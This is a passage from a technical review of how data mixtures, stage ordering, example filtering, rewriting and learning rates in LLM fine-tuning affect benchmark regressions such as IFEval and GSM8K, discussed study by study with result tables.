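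Something similar happened with ZTE's reasoning model. The team gave the base model some initial training, ran short trials with different shares of mathematics, code and science, and fitted a regression model to predict the average gain from those shares. The best predicted mixture was 60% mathematics, 20% code and 20% science. In the final stage, ZTE trained on 400,000 examples in these proportions plus 30,000 instruction-following examples. The model beat Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on LiveCodeBench (68.25 against 65.78) and AIME'24 (80.83 against 76.00), but scored only 66.54 on IFEval, against 85.00. The search for the best mixture had not included instruction data. ZTE expected a weak IFEval score from SFT alone and hoped that reinforcement learning would largely close the gap.

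Mixing methods often optimise an average across tasks. *Olmix* (2026), which describes the mixing method used throughout the development of Olmo 3, also minimises an unweighted average over all downstream tasks. A developer can instead give important tasks more weight or choose data separately for each task. *SUPERNOVA* (2026) describes a version of the second approach for reinforcement learning data, which ranks the sources for every subtask and combines the top few from each ranking. A source can then be included even if it helps with just one subtask.

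Trials on single sources can also show which ones interfere with a task. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) maps these effects in each direction, since one source can help with another's task without the reverse being true. For one target task, Skill-It, an existing selection method, chose a mixture containing a harmful source, and the resulting model scored 17.54 points below one trained on the mixture chosen from the map. In another case, a mixture chosen by similarity left out both the harmful source and the most helpful one, and scored 9.68 points lower. Skill-It did better in three comparisons, by at most 1.45 points. Each comparison used one training seed and targeted one task. Because mixtures chosen from the map were built for a single task and contained only three or four of the seven sources on average, a developer would still need to check the other tasks.

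### Ordering the stages

A developer can train on the same data in a different order. *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compares four schedules for training LLaMA base models on mathematics, code and general conversations. In the schedule it proposes, Dual-stage Mixed Fine-tuning (DMT), the model trains first on all the mathematics and code, then on the conversations mixed with a small fraction, *k*, of the earlier data. Reusing earlier data in this way is a form of replay.

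The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models, with *k* set to 1/256. MT-Bench is a chat benchmark that GPT-4 scores out of 10.

| Schedule | GSM8K, 7B | HumanEval, 7B | MT-Bench, 7B | GSM8K, 33B | HumanEval, 33B | MT-Bench, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 47.53 | 14.63 | 5.76 | 56.69 | 18.90 | 6.07 |
| Code, then mathematics, then conversations | 31.39 | 15.85 | 5.72 | 47.27 | 24.80 | 6.73 |
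| Code and mathematics, then conversations | 32.60 | 15.24 | 6.02 | 44.24 | 24.40 | 6.43 |
| DMT | 41.92 | 17.68 | 6.08 | 56.36 | 25.00 | 6.73 |

Compared with the same two stages without replay, DMT raised GSM8K scores by 9.3 points for the smaller model and 12.1 for the larger one. It replayed very little data. For example, 1/256 of the code dataset is only about 80 of its roughly 20,000 examples. Recovery with so little replay suggests that training on conversations had suppressed much of the mathematical skill without erasing it. The HumanEval gains are less certain because the benchmark has only 164 problems, and the 7B model solved only four more of them.

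DMT is not always better than mixing everything together. For the 7B model, it scored 5.6 points lower on GSM8K and 0.32 higher on MT-Bench. For the 33B model, the mathematics score barely changed and both other scores improved. DMT uses almost the same amount of training as ordinary mixing, but *k* needs tuning. As Dong and colleagues raised *k* from 1/256 to 1/4, the specialised scores rose and the general one fell.

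They also tested whether the amount of data or its ratio mattered more. They kept all the examples of one kind and varied the other kind from 1/256 of its examples to all of them. MT-Bench scores hardly changed as they added mathematics and code to the conversations, and GSM8K scores hardly changed as they added conversations. They concluded that a skill depends mainly on the amount of data for it, not on its share of the mixture. This counts against the simplest form of the skew explanation, in which a task suffers merely because other data outnumber its own.

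Code was an exception, because HumanEval scores fluctuated as the number of conversations grew. Dong and colleagues think this happened because the conversations contained code in a different format from the code dataset. The conflicts between skills weakened when they removed the conversations about code and mathematics, which cut the set from 86,000 to 63,000. A second source of data for the same skill can therefore do harm if its format differs from the one the test requires.

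Later evidence partly supports the finding about amounts. In the Tülu 3 experiments, removing all the mathematics data raised every other source's share by more than half without changing its amount, and most scores outside mathematics barely changed. The distinction between share and amount has little practical use when the total is fixed, because a developer can't raise one source's share without reducing the amount of another. It matters when the total can grow, since the developer can then repair a weak task by adding examples without removing any others.

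Researchers agree less about the order of the data. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a first stage of diverse instructions and a second with much more mathematics and code, the reverse of DMT. ZTE trained on short mathematics solutions before long ones. Compared with using all 150,000 examples together, this raised AIME'24 from 55.00 to 57.08 and the six-benchmark average from 44.64 to 44.98, but lowered IFEval from 26.80 to 22.92. Training on only the 75,000 long solutions gave a higher average (46.61) and a higher IFEval score (32.35) than either approach, so the short solutions may have done more harm than any reordering could repair.

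### Predicting the best weights

Trying every possible mixture is too expensive, so some methods predict the results from small trials. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, model the held-out loss for each domain *i* as

*L*ᵢ ≈ *C*ᵢ × (*N*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ × *M*ᵢ^αᵢ)^(−βᵢ) + *E*ᵢ

Here *N*ᵢ is the number of training tokens from domain *i*, and *M*ᵢ is the number from all other domains. The term *k*ᵢ*M*ᵢ^αᵢ converts the other data into an equivalent amount of data from domain *i*. *E*ᵢ is the loss that no amount of data can remove, *C*ᵢ sets the size of the removable part, and βᵢ sets how quickly that part shrinks as data is added. For instruction data and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the fitted β was 0.051. If we ignore transfer from other domains, doubling the instruction data therefore shrinks the removable part of the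 loss by about 3.5%.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on equal, small amounts of every domain.
2. For each domain in turn, retrain with a third, half, twice and three times as much of its data, keeping the others fixed.
3. Fit the five parameters for each domain to the resulting losses.
4. Find the shares that minimise the sum of the predicted losses for the full budget.

With *K* domains, this takes 4*K* + 1 small runs, or 13 runs for three domains and 25 for six. In the three-domain experiments, each domain started with 660,000 tokens. The 13 datasets add up to about 29 million tokens, while a single run at the largest budget Li and colleagues tested uses 200 million.

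The predicted weights were compared with a search over 21 mixtures of instructions, mathematics and code, for four models and three budgets. On average, the predicted weights gave an overall perplexity 0.66% above that of the best mixture in the search. The largest gap in any domain was about 4.6%, on instructions, for the smallest model at the largest budget. The best weights also changed with the budget, so a ratio that works in a small trial may not suit the full run.

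In a separate test, the method produced a mixture of 67.7% general instructions and 32.3% medical questions for training a medical model. The model's accuracy on medical questions was 76.8%, compared with 76.4% after training on medical data alone. The gain is negligible, but replacing two thirds of the medical data with general instructions did not reduce accuracy.

The model has two weaknesses that matter for regressions. It can't represent interference, because its transfer term is always positive, which means data from other domains can only help. It is also hard to fit. The amount of other data stays fixed during each domain's trials, so the trials can determine only a single number that combines *k* and α.

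Li and colleagues also prove a theorem, "No Domains Left Behind", which guarantees that the best mixture never gives zero weight to a domain whose data would reduce the total loss faster than the data already included. This prevents some obvious neglect, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will do at least as well on every task as it did before training.

Other methods may greatly reduce the compute these searches need. *FastMix* (2026) reports that its search over SFT data took 2.2 GPU-hours, compared with 115.9 for RegMix, an older method. RegMix trains many small models on different mixtures and uses regression to predict the best one (*CausalMix*, 2026). FastMix optimised its mixture for only two mathematics benchmarks, but the mixture also did best among those compared on LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond.

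### Lower loss and lower scores

Most of these methods assume that a lower loss on held-out examples means a better score. Li and colleagues tested this assumption by changing the weights of the six skills in the Tülu 3 data while keeping the total number of tokens fixed. These are the results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with the original mixture first and the optimised one second.

| Skill | Share of tokens, % | Held-out perplexity | Benchmark | Score |
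|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 16.4 → 19.3 | 3.527 → 3.409 | AGIEval | 47.7 → 53.8 |
| Knowledge | 5.8 → 16.9 | 1.880 → 1.774 | MMLU | 75.4 → 76.5 |
| Mathematics | 57.8 → 12.8 | 1.290 → 1.374 | GSM8K | 86.1 → 80.4 |
| Code | 13.3 → 10.1 | 1.681 → 1.638 | HumanEval | 44.5 → 68.3 |
| Precise instructions | 2.1 → 15.6 | 2.167 → 2.056 | IFEval | 65.3 → 51.2 |
| Safety | 4.7 → 25.3 | 2.214 → 2.231 | ToxiGen and TruthfulQA | 47.4 → 52.7 |
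| **Average** | | **2.127 → 2.080** | | **61.1 → 63.8** |

Precise instructions got more than seven times their original share of the mixture. Perplexity on held-out instructions improved, but IFEval fell by 14.1 points, the largest drop in the table, which the losses alone would not have revealed. For safety, perplexity got slightly worse while the score improved.

The average improved only because of HumanEval. The average of the other five benchmarks fell from 64.4 to 62.9. The original mixture's HumanEval score looks suspicious, since an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture scored higher (47.0). A format failure may have lowered the larger model's score, and the paper's figures can't rule this out.

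Li and colleagues suggest that IFEval fell because they had to repeat the precise instructions many times to reach the new share, which may have caused overfitting. For the 8B Llama model, held-out perplexity on these instructions worsened from 2.280 to 2.581, and IFEval fell from 54.5 to 48.2. At 70B, perplexity improved, which makes ordinary overfitting less likely. But the held-out examples came from the same source as the training data, so they wouldn't reveal overfitting to that source's style. Li and colleagues recommend generating new examples instead of repeating old ones.

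They found an even weaker link with another collection, Orca, which they divided by source instead of by skill. For the 70B model, the optimised weights gave the lowest average perplexity of the four mixtures tested. Yet the benchmark average fell from 57.2 with the original weights to 54.8, and the safety score fell from 51.1 to 44.3. Li and colleagues blame a mismatch between the held-out data and the benchmarks. By contrast, *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026), which also selects data by held-out loss, describes that loss as tracking benchmark gains in similar settings. That may hold when the held-out examples closely resemble the benchmark, but the IFEval result shows that dividing the data by skill isn't always enough to ensure it.

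### Adjusting weights from the training curves

Zhang (2026), in *DomainPilot*, avoids the small trials by recording the loss for each domain during an ordinary SFT run, which slows training by less than 1%. The method then fits a curve to each domain's loss,

*L*ᵢ(*D*) = *a*ᵢ × *D*^(−αᵢ) + *b*ᵢ

where *D* is the number of training steps, and multiplies the domain's old share by a score with three factors. A domain gets more data if its final loss *b* is high, if its speed of learning α is low, or if its current loss is still far above *b*. The shares are then rescaled to add up to 100%, and the developer trains again.

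Zhang tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with data from eight domains. Compared with the old mixture, the new one had 25% more data for software agents, 15% more for software engineering, 12% more for science and 8% less for chat.

| Benchmark | Original mixture | DomainPilot | Alibaba's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 69.8 | 71.8 | 73.9 |
| AIME'24 | 41.1 | 42.9 | 48.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 23.2 | 27.0 | 33.2 |
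| BFCL v3 (calling software tools) | 54.5 | 58.1 | 56.6 |

All four scores rose without additional data. The largest gains were in code and tool use, the areas whose share of the data increased most. However, the evidence for the scoring rule is weak. The fits explain only 18% to 64% of the variation in the losses. In four of the five published curves, *a* is about 10⁻¹¹ or smaller, so the curve is practically flat and the learning speed α is meaningless. A higher *b* also raises the score, even though *b* is by definition the part of the loss that more data cannot reduce.

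The eight domains included instruction following and safety, but Zhang published no curves or benchmark scores for these two, so readers cannot tell from the published results whether the new mixture damaged either skill. Zhang planned a second stage to measure how the domains affect one another, but had not run it.

### Protecting the worst task

A method that minimises a total across tasks can give some tasks no weight. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) chooses weights for 309 instruction tasks and includes a setting that keeps the mixture broad. Lowering this setting reduced the number of tasks with any weight from 206 to 67, and setting it to zero put all the weight on a single task.

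Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the total with the worst case. It looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

max over groups *g* of *L*_g(θ)

so training concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. *STaR-DRO* (2026) points out the cost: giving difficult groups more weight leaves relatively less for the easy ones, which can make the trade-off with overall performance unnecessarily sharp.

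Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, apply a related idea to the choice of training data. Losses change as the model learns, and each small batch shows the current loss only for the sources it contains, so their sampler has to estimate which source is worst from partly outdated information. They prove that its total shortfall over *T* steps grows no faster than roughly *T*^¾, which means the limit on the average shortfall per step halves when training runs sixteen times as long. In experiments with SFT, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, the sampler improved results for the worst group with negligible overhead.

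These methods protect only groups within the training data, so they don't protect a benchmark whose format has no examples in the mixture. A high loss is also a poor sign of a regression, because some kinds of text are always hard to predict. Comparing each group's loss with its value at the starting checkpoint would make more sense. Even that comparison would have missed the fall in IFEval score for Li and colleagues' 70B model if the model's loss on precise instructions had also improved.

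A more direct safeguard is to set a limit for each benchmark before comparing mixtures. Suppose a developer rejects any mixture that scores more than 5 points below the original on any of Li and colleagues' six benchmarks. For the 70B Llama model, the optimised mixture fails on both IFEval and GSM8K, and the two mixtures that weight the skills equally fail on IFEval. For the 8B model, the optimised mixture fails only on IFEval. For Qwen2.5-32B, the optimised mixture passes because it scores higher than the original on all six benchmarks, including IFEval, which rose from 57.7 to 61.3.

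## Filtering and rewriting examples

Reweighting a mixture changes how much of each source the model trains on but treats all examples in a source alike. Filtering scores each example and removes those that score too low. If 10% of the answers in a mathematics dataset are wrong, halving the dataset's share of the mixture still leaves 10% of its answers wrong, whereas a filter can remove the wrong answers and keep the rest.

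A filter also changes the mixture, often without anybody choosing the new proportions, because some tasks score better than others.

### Quality filters that create skew

In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label nearly two million SFT examples from two open datasets, the Tülu 3 mixture and Hugging Face's SmolTalk, which was built for small chat models. The model assigned each example to one of 12 task categories and rated the clarity of its prompt from "very poor" to "excellent". The ratings differed greatly by task. The last column below shows what would happen to the Tülu 3 data if a developer kept only the excellent prompts.

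| Task | Share of the data | Prompts rated excellent | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 96% | 55% |
| Information seeking | 25% | 34% | 14% |
| Coding | 15% | 71% | 17% |
| Everything else | 24% | 38% | 14% |

The filter has no rule about subjects, but mathematics would make up more than half of the data it keeps. Mathematics problems usually contain everything needed to answer them, while people asking for advice or information often leave something out. The ratings also depend on the model used. On samples of 30,000 examples, Qwen2-72B-Instruct rated far more prompts excellent than the Llama model did.

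Filters can also favour long answers. ZTE's team ranked mathematics examples for *NebulaExp-8B* by length and trained on the longest 100,000. The resulting model scored 9.58 points above Qwen3-8B on AIME'24 but 5.36 below it on IFEval. A model trained on the 100,000 examples with the lowest IFD scored 1.66 points above Qwen3-8B on AIME'24 and 0.92 below it on IFEval. Both sets contained the same number of mathematics examples, so the selection rule alone changed the IFEval score by more than 4 points. A third selection took 80% of its examples from the longest and 20% at random. Of the six mathematics-only models tested on LiveBench, the one trained on this selection had the highest reasoning score and the lowest scores for coding, instruction following and language.

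The formula used to score examples can favour responses of a certain length. IFD divides a response's loss with the instruction by its loss without it. ZTE also tried using the difference between the two losses, but this favoured short responses, whose loss falls sharply when the instruction is included. Selecting examples by the highest ratio raised the AIME'25 score to 12.08 points above Qwen3-8B's, compared with 2.50 points above when selecting by the largest difference.

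Long examples do not always hurt instruction following. In ZTE's trials for its reasoning model, training on 75,000 long solutions gave an IFEval score more than 5 points higher than training on 75,000 hard ones. So the effect of a length filter has to be measured for each dataset and model.

### TuluTalk

Djuhera and colleagues used their labels to build a smaller mixture called TuluTalk. They scored the responses as well as the prompts. For single-turn examples, the score was a reward model's rating of the response minus its rating of another model's response to the same prompt. For longer conversations, the Llama model assigned a score from 0 to 5. Nearly 90% of those conversations received a 5, so this score did little to separate good examples from bad ones.

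They first tested a pure quality filter on 100,000 examples from each dataset. It kept only examples with an excellent prompt and a response that scored 5 (for conversations) or above the median (for single turns). About 80,000 examples remained. Information seeking fell to 12% of the data, from 25% in Tülu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk.

The revised filter readmits some examples from task categories whose share has fallen by more than a set threshold. These examples have either excellent prompts and slightly weaker responses or good prompts and very strong responses. The filter readmitted about 3,000 examples. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent.

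| Benchmark | Tülu 3 sample | SmolTalk sample | Quality filter | Revised filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 66.03 | 65.66 | 64.38 | 63.94 |
| HumanEval | 50.61 | 52.44 | 48.76 | 51.22 |
| GSM8K | 65.88 | 67.70 | 66.64 | 69.45 |
| **Average of 14 benchmarks** | **48.07** | **48.88** | **48.33** | **48.55** |

The quality filter lowered IFEval and HumanEval relative to both unfiltered samples. Djuhera and colleagues attributed the drop to the loss of categories rich in instruction-following examples. But when those categories were restored, Llama's IFEval score fell by another 0.44 points, while that of a smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B, rose from 49.19 to 52.50. Llama's HumanEval score recovered by about four problems. The filter clearly skewed the mixture, but these results are only weak evidence that the skew lowered the scores.

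Applying the revised filter to the full datasets produced 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tülu 3 and 27% fewer than SmolTalk. Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset, then ran DPO with the Tülu 3 preference data.

| Benchmark | Base model | Tülu 3, SFT | SmolTalk, SFT | TuluTalk, SFT | TuluTalk, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.03 | 62.90 | 62.88 | 63.91 | 62.58 |
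| MMLU-Pro | 32.71 | 28.73 | 31.76 | 30.17 | 31.32 |
| GPQA | 31.46 | 27.77 | 28.78 | 29.28 | 28.69 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 46.48 | 39.06 | 45.50 | 43.50 | 44.91 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.22 | 46.41 | 55.74 | 53.16 | 61.67 |
| ARC-Challenge | 54.69 | 54.61 | 59.04 | 57.42 | 60.75 |
| MuSR (reasoning over stories) | 37.96 | 42.86 | 38.49 | 40.62 | 39.02 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 61.44 | 60.87 | 61.54 | 62.98 | 68.64 |
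| WinoGrande (common sense) | 76.87 | 76.64 | 77.19 | 79.22 | 79.01 |
| IFEval | 12.45 | 74.09 | 74.51 | 74.84 | 81.51 |
| GSM8K | 50.64 | 74.37 | 74.75 | 74.84 | 74.75 |
| MATH | 5.97 | 12.31 | 10.42 | 11.96 | 13.52 |
| HumanEval | 34.76 | 58.54 | 54.51 | 56.49 | 55.66 |
| HumanEval+ | 28.66 | 45.37 | 44.27 | 44.33 | 41.10 |
| **Average** | **41.74** | **50.32** | **51.38** | **51.62** | **53.08** |

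SFT on TuluTalk raised the average by almost 10 points, and IFEval accounted for 45% of that rise. Scores on the first four benchmarks were below the base model's after both SFT and DPO. SFT on each of the three datasets lowered these four scores, so the losses are not specific to TuluTalk. The loss on BIG-Bench Hard depended heavily on the dataset. It was 7.42 points with Tülu 3, 2.98 with TuluTalk and 0.98 with SmolTalk. The loss on MMLU was 1.12 points with TuluTalk and just over 2 with each of the other datasets. The prompts for both benchmarks contained solved examples, so the base model was not at a particular disadvantage.

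TuluTalk's lead of 0.24 points over SmolTalk is too small to mean much, since the averages of Lambert and colleagues' five runs on a single mixture varied by 0.3. The result does show that a smaller mixture can do about as well. Joining the two datasets without filtering gave 1.98 million examples and an average of 50.74, which is below TuluTalk's. The unfiltered mixture still scored higher than TuluTalk on GSM8K (77.03) and BIG-Bench Hard (44.99). A random selection of 808,000 examples would have been a useful control for separating the effect of the filter from that of dataset size.

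### Wrong answers

Filtering for correctness is narrower than filtering for quality. ZTE's correctness checks depend on the task. For mathematics, a language model examines the reasoning and calculation, with help from software tools and other models' answers. Code must pass every available test. For precise instructions, a program checks that the response meets requirements such as a word limit or a required keyword. When there is no reference answer, a large Qwen model judges the response.

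In one set of 100,000 examples that ZTE had already selected by IFD and length, 7,106 failed these checks. The team trained one model with the failed examples and one without them.

| Benchmark | Change after removing the failed examples | Score with them | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'25 | +7.09 | 22.08 | 29.17 |
| AIME'24 | +3.75 | 28.75 | 32.50 |
| IFEval | +2.21 | 81.15 | 83.36 |
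| LiveCodeBench v5 | +1.20 | 25.75 | 26.95 |
| MATH-500 | −0.62 | 86.67 | 86.05 |

The IFEval gain is the most relevant to skew. ZTE added no instruction-following examples, yet the score rose above Qwen3-8B's 82.62. Wrong answers in the training data explained part of the earlier shortfall, which a developer might have blamed on too few instruction-following examples. This is plausibly because a failed response often doesn't do what its prompt asks, so training on it teaches the model to ignore instructions. Wrong answers may also cause some of the losses that other studies attribute to skew.

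The size of the effect is uncertain. The AIME'25 gain equals about two of the 30 questions, although ZTE averaged 16 attempts at each. The comparison uses one training run per dataset, and ZTE did not try removing 7,106 examples at random. Hard problems probably fail the checks more often than easy ones, so the filter may have changed the mix of problems as well as the accuracy of the answers. Even so, it makes sense to check answers before running mixture experiments. Otherwise, researchers may blame a source's subject or format for harm caused by its high error rate.

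### Scoring preference pairs by risk

Correctness is harder to define for preference data, where both responses may be acceptable even though one is better. Kim and colleagues instead tried to predict which pairs would damage a model's other abilities. Their method, BALIGN, gives each pair three risk scores and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals.

**Reference margin.** Let *m* be the average log-probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, both measured before preference training. The risk is

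(1 − α) × *m* if *m* is positive, and α × (−*m*) if *m* is negative

A large positive margin means that the model already favours the chosen response, so it has little to learn from the pair. DPO still trains on the pair at full strength because every pair starts with the same weight. A large negative margin means that training has to reverse a strong existing preference. For Llama, Kim and colleagues set α to 0.25, which makes a positive margin three times as risky as a negative one of the same size.

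**Length difference.** Let *d* be the number of tokens in the chosen response minus the number in the rejected one. The risk is

(1 − γ) × *d* if *d* is positive, and γ × (−*d*) if *d* is negative

With γ at 0.5, the setting for Llama, this is half the difference in length. The reason for penalising it comes from the quantity that DPO tries to increase. If *c* and *r* are the average changes in log-probability per token for the chosen and rejected responses, then

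*C* − *R* = (average of *c* and *r*) × *d* + (*c* − *r*) × (average length)

Only the second term depends on the model distinguishing the two responses. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100. If training makes every token in both responses 1% more likely, *C* − *R* rises by about 2, even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better.

**Word overlap.** The third score measures how much the words in the prompt and chosen response overlap with those in a collection of general tasks. TF-IDF turns each text into a list of word weights, which are high for words that are common in that text but rare elsewhere. The risk score is the average cosine similarity between the pair's weights and those of each general text, and it ranges from 0 (no shared words) to 1.

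Each score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the dataset, and

total risk = margin risk + length risk + λ × overlap risk

with λ at 1 for Llama and 2 for Qwen. Computing all this takes at most one pass of the original model over the data, far less than methods that calculate a gradient for every example.

### What each score predicts

Kim and colleagues tested each score separately by sorting the pairs by that score, dividing them into five equal groups and training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each group. "Loss" below is the drop in the average of MMLU, IFEval, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval and GSM8K. "Gain" is the rise in preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Both are in points.

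| Group | Margin: loss | Margin: gain | Length: loss | Length: gain | Overlap: loss | Overlap: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 | 1.43 | 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 | 0.73 | 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 | 0.84 | 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 3.12 | 0.85 | 1.67 |

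The groups are the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the differences. The reference margin gives the clearest result. The riskiest fifth of pairs did by far the most damage and taught the model the least, so removing them loses little. Length difference also predicts damage, but less consistently.

Word overlap did not predict damage in this test, since the loss showed no trend from one group to the next. Kim and colleagues had argued that pairs sharing vocabulary with general tasks would interfere with those tasks. High overlap was associated with a smaller preference gain, so the score is still useful, but not for the reason they proposed.

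### How much comes from using less data

The main experiments used HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences with separate sets for helpfulness and harmlessness, each with about 43,000 training pairs. BALIGN kept 5% of each set, a little over 2,000 pairs. The experiments compared it with other methods, including random selection and Selective DPO, which keeps the pairs that helper models learn most easily. These are the scores for Llama on the harmlessness data, in percent.

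| Benchmark | Before DPO | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN 5% | Selective DPO 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.78 | 65.66 | 67.72 | 67.97 | 64.86 |
| IFEval | 80.55 | 74.12 | 79.34 | 78.63 | 68.59 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.62 | 79.86 | 83.19 | 82.59 | 82.08 |
| HumanEval | 66.46 | 60.98 | 65.85 | 65.85 | 64.63 |
| GSM8K | 84.91 | 76.57 | 82.79 | 84.61 | 77.10 |
| **Average** | **76.86** | **71.44** | **75.78** | **75.93** | **71.45** |
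| Preference accuracy | 45.25 | 53.92 | 52.25 | 56.07 | 55.78 |

Training on all the pairs lowered general ability by 5.42 points, compared with 0.93 for BALIGN's selection and 1.08 for a random selection. Random selection therefore achieved 97% of BALIGN's reduction in this loss, so most of the benefit came from using less data. BALIGN's main advantage here was in learning the preferences, where it gained 10.82 points, compared with 7.00 for random selection and 8.67 for the full set.

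The other settings give BALIGN somewhat more credit for protecting general ability. Again, all figures are in points.

| Model and data | Loss: all pairs | Loss: random 5% | Loss: BALIGN | Gain: all pairs | Gain: random 5% | Gain: BALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 | 2.09 | 0.86 | 3.76 | 3.16 | 4.61 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 8.67 | 7.00 | 10.82 |
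| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 3.33 | 1.92 | 3.39 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 8.06 | 3.46 | 8.37 |

In the three settings other than Llama on harmlessness, random selection accounts for 58% to 73% of the saving. For Llama on helpfulness, BALIGN leads random selection by 1.23 points, but 1.10 of those points come from nine HumanEval problems.

Using fewer pairs also means fewer training steps. Every run went through its data three times in batches of 128, so the full harmlessness set took about 1,000 steps and a 5% selection about 50. Stopping the full run early might have protected general ability just as well, but Kim and colleagues do not report that comparison.

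Training on a smaller dataset doesn't always prevent regressions, though. Selective DPO also used only 5% of the pairs, but its average loss was almost the same as with the full set, and its IFEval score was 5.5 points lower than with the full set.

BALIGN's IFEval scores were 1.0 to 2.1 points below the starting checkpoint's in all four settings, a drop that its averages don't show. Random selection scored higher in three of them and the same in the fourth. The word-overlap score also uses examples from the same benchmark datasets as the tests, so it is unclear how well the method would protect a task that the developer had not thought to include.

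Whether to remove pairs of unequal length depends on what the training is for. A strict length filter would probably have removed many of the pairs to which *CantoneseLLM v2* attributes its larger model's format failures, but also many of those that taught the smaller model to reason again.

### Rewriting answers in the model's own style

Rewriting an example changes its wording or format but keeps any useful content that would be lost by removing it. ZTE did this on a large scale by having two larger Qwen models answer every prompt again, which gave its data a uniform style. Self-distillation goes further and uses the model's own style, to teach the model the new material without also teaching it a different way of writing.

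*Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. A frozen copy of the model receives the prompt together with the example answer, and an instruction to put the answer in its own words.
2. The model in training receives only the prompt and writes a response.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities for each token of that response toward the copy's.

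The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

loss = KL(model given the prompt ‖ frozen copy given the prompt and the example answer)

This may do less damage because it penalizes reasonable alternatives less. Suppose the next word in the example answer is "big", and the model gives "big" a probability of 30% and "large" 60%. In ordinary SFT, the target is 100% for "big", so the push on the score for "large" is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. A copy of the model that has the answer in its prompt might give "big" 70% and "large" 25%. If training uses those figures as targets with the usual SFT loss, the push on "large" is only 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.35, and the model still learns to prefer "big".

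*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of self-distillation in 1,200 training runs, using two instruction-tuned models and five new tasks. The versions differed in the source of the response, whether the copy of the model stays frozen or is gradually updated to follow the model being trained, and the direction of the KL divergence. Models trained with ordinary SFT learned the new task best in most cases, but most versions of self-distillation preserved more general ability than SFT for the same amount of learning.

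General ability here means an average over five benchmarks, and results on single tasks are less consistent. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares SFT, the procedure above and a variant called GCD after training on LiveNews, a test of learning new knowledge. The table gives three models' scores after SFT, in percent, with SFT's rank among the three methods in brackets.

| Benchmark | First model | Second model | Third model |
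|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.86 (last) | 67.13 (second) | 66.27 (last) |
| HellaSwag | 74.37 (last) | 72.40 (last) | 77.99 (last) |
| WinoGrande | 67.80 (last) | 70.09 (second) | 71.90 (last) |
| TruthfulQA | 36.78 (last) | 36.46 (last) | 38.48 (last) |
| IFEval | 43.41 (second) | 27.31 (first) | 47.78 (last) |

SFT was never the best method on the four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. On IFEval, it ranked first for one model, second for the next and last for the third. The second model scored only 27.31 after SFT, and even lower after either kind of self-distillation. Rewriting therefore isn't guaranteed to preserve instruction following, which fine-tuning often damages. On another new task, using software tools, all four models tested learned more with GCD than with SFT and kept a similar average on the older benchmarks.

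Self-distillation can also remove the format that the developer wanted to teach, because a model that answers every question in paragraphs may rewrite a one-letter answer as a paragraph. The closest evidence comes from tasks that Zuin and colleagues designed to contradict what the models already did, such as arithmetic in base nine. On these tasks, the models learned much more when the copy with access to the answer wrote the training responses than when the model in training wrote them, and their general ability was almost the same either way. For a format that a model rarely produces unprompted, it is probably better to have the copy write the responses and then check that they are still correct and in the required format.

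## Changing the training instead of the data

A developer can test how much of a regression is due to the data by training on the same examples in a different way. If the lost score comes back, the data alone did not cause the regression, but they may still have contributed, since a skewed dataset might do harm only when training is too aggressive. A useful remedy must also let the model learn the new task, because any method that hardly changes the model will prevent forgetting without teaching it the task.

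### A smaller learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that lowering it prevents much of the damage from SFT while the model learns the new task about as well. They fine-tuned models on MedCalc and on ESCI, a product-classification dataset from online shopping, because open models do badly on both, which gives developers a reason to fine-tune.

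These MedCalc results come from the Paper Notes website's summary of the paper and are averaged over the models tested and converted to percent. L2 regularisation penalises the squared distance from the starting weights. FLOW gives less weight to examples that are hard for the original model, and TALR treats individual tokens similarly.

| Method | MedCalc, rate 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 10⁻⁶ | MedCalc, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
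|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| L2 regularisation | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
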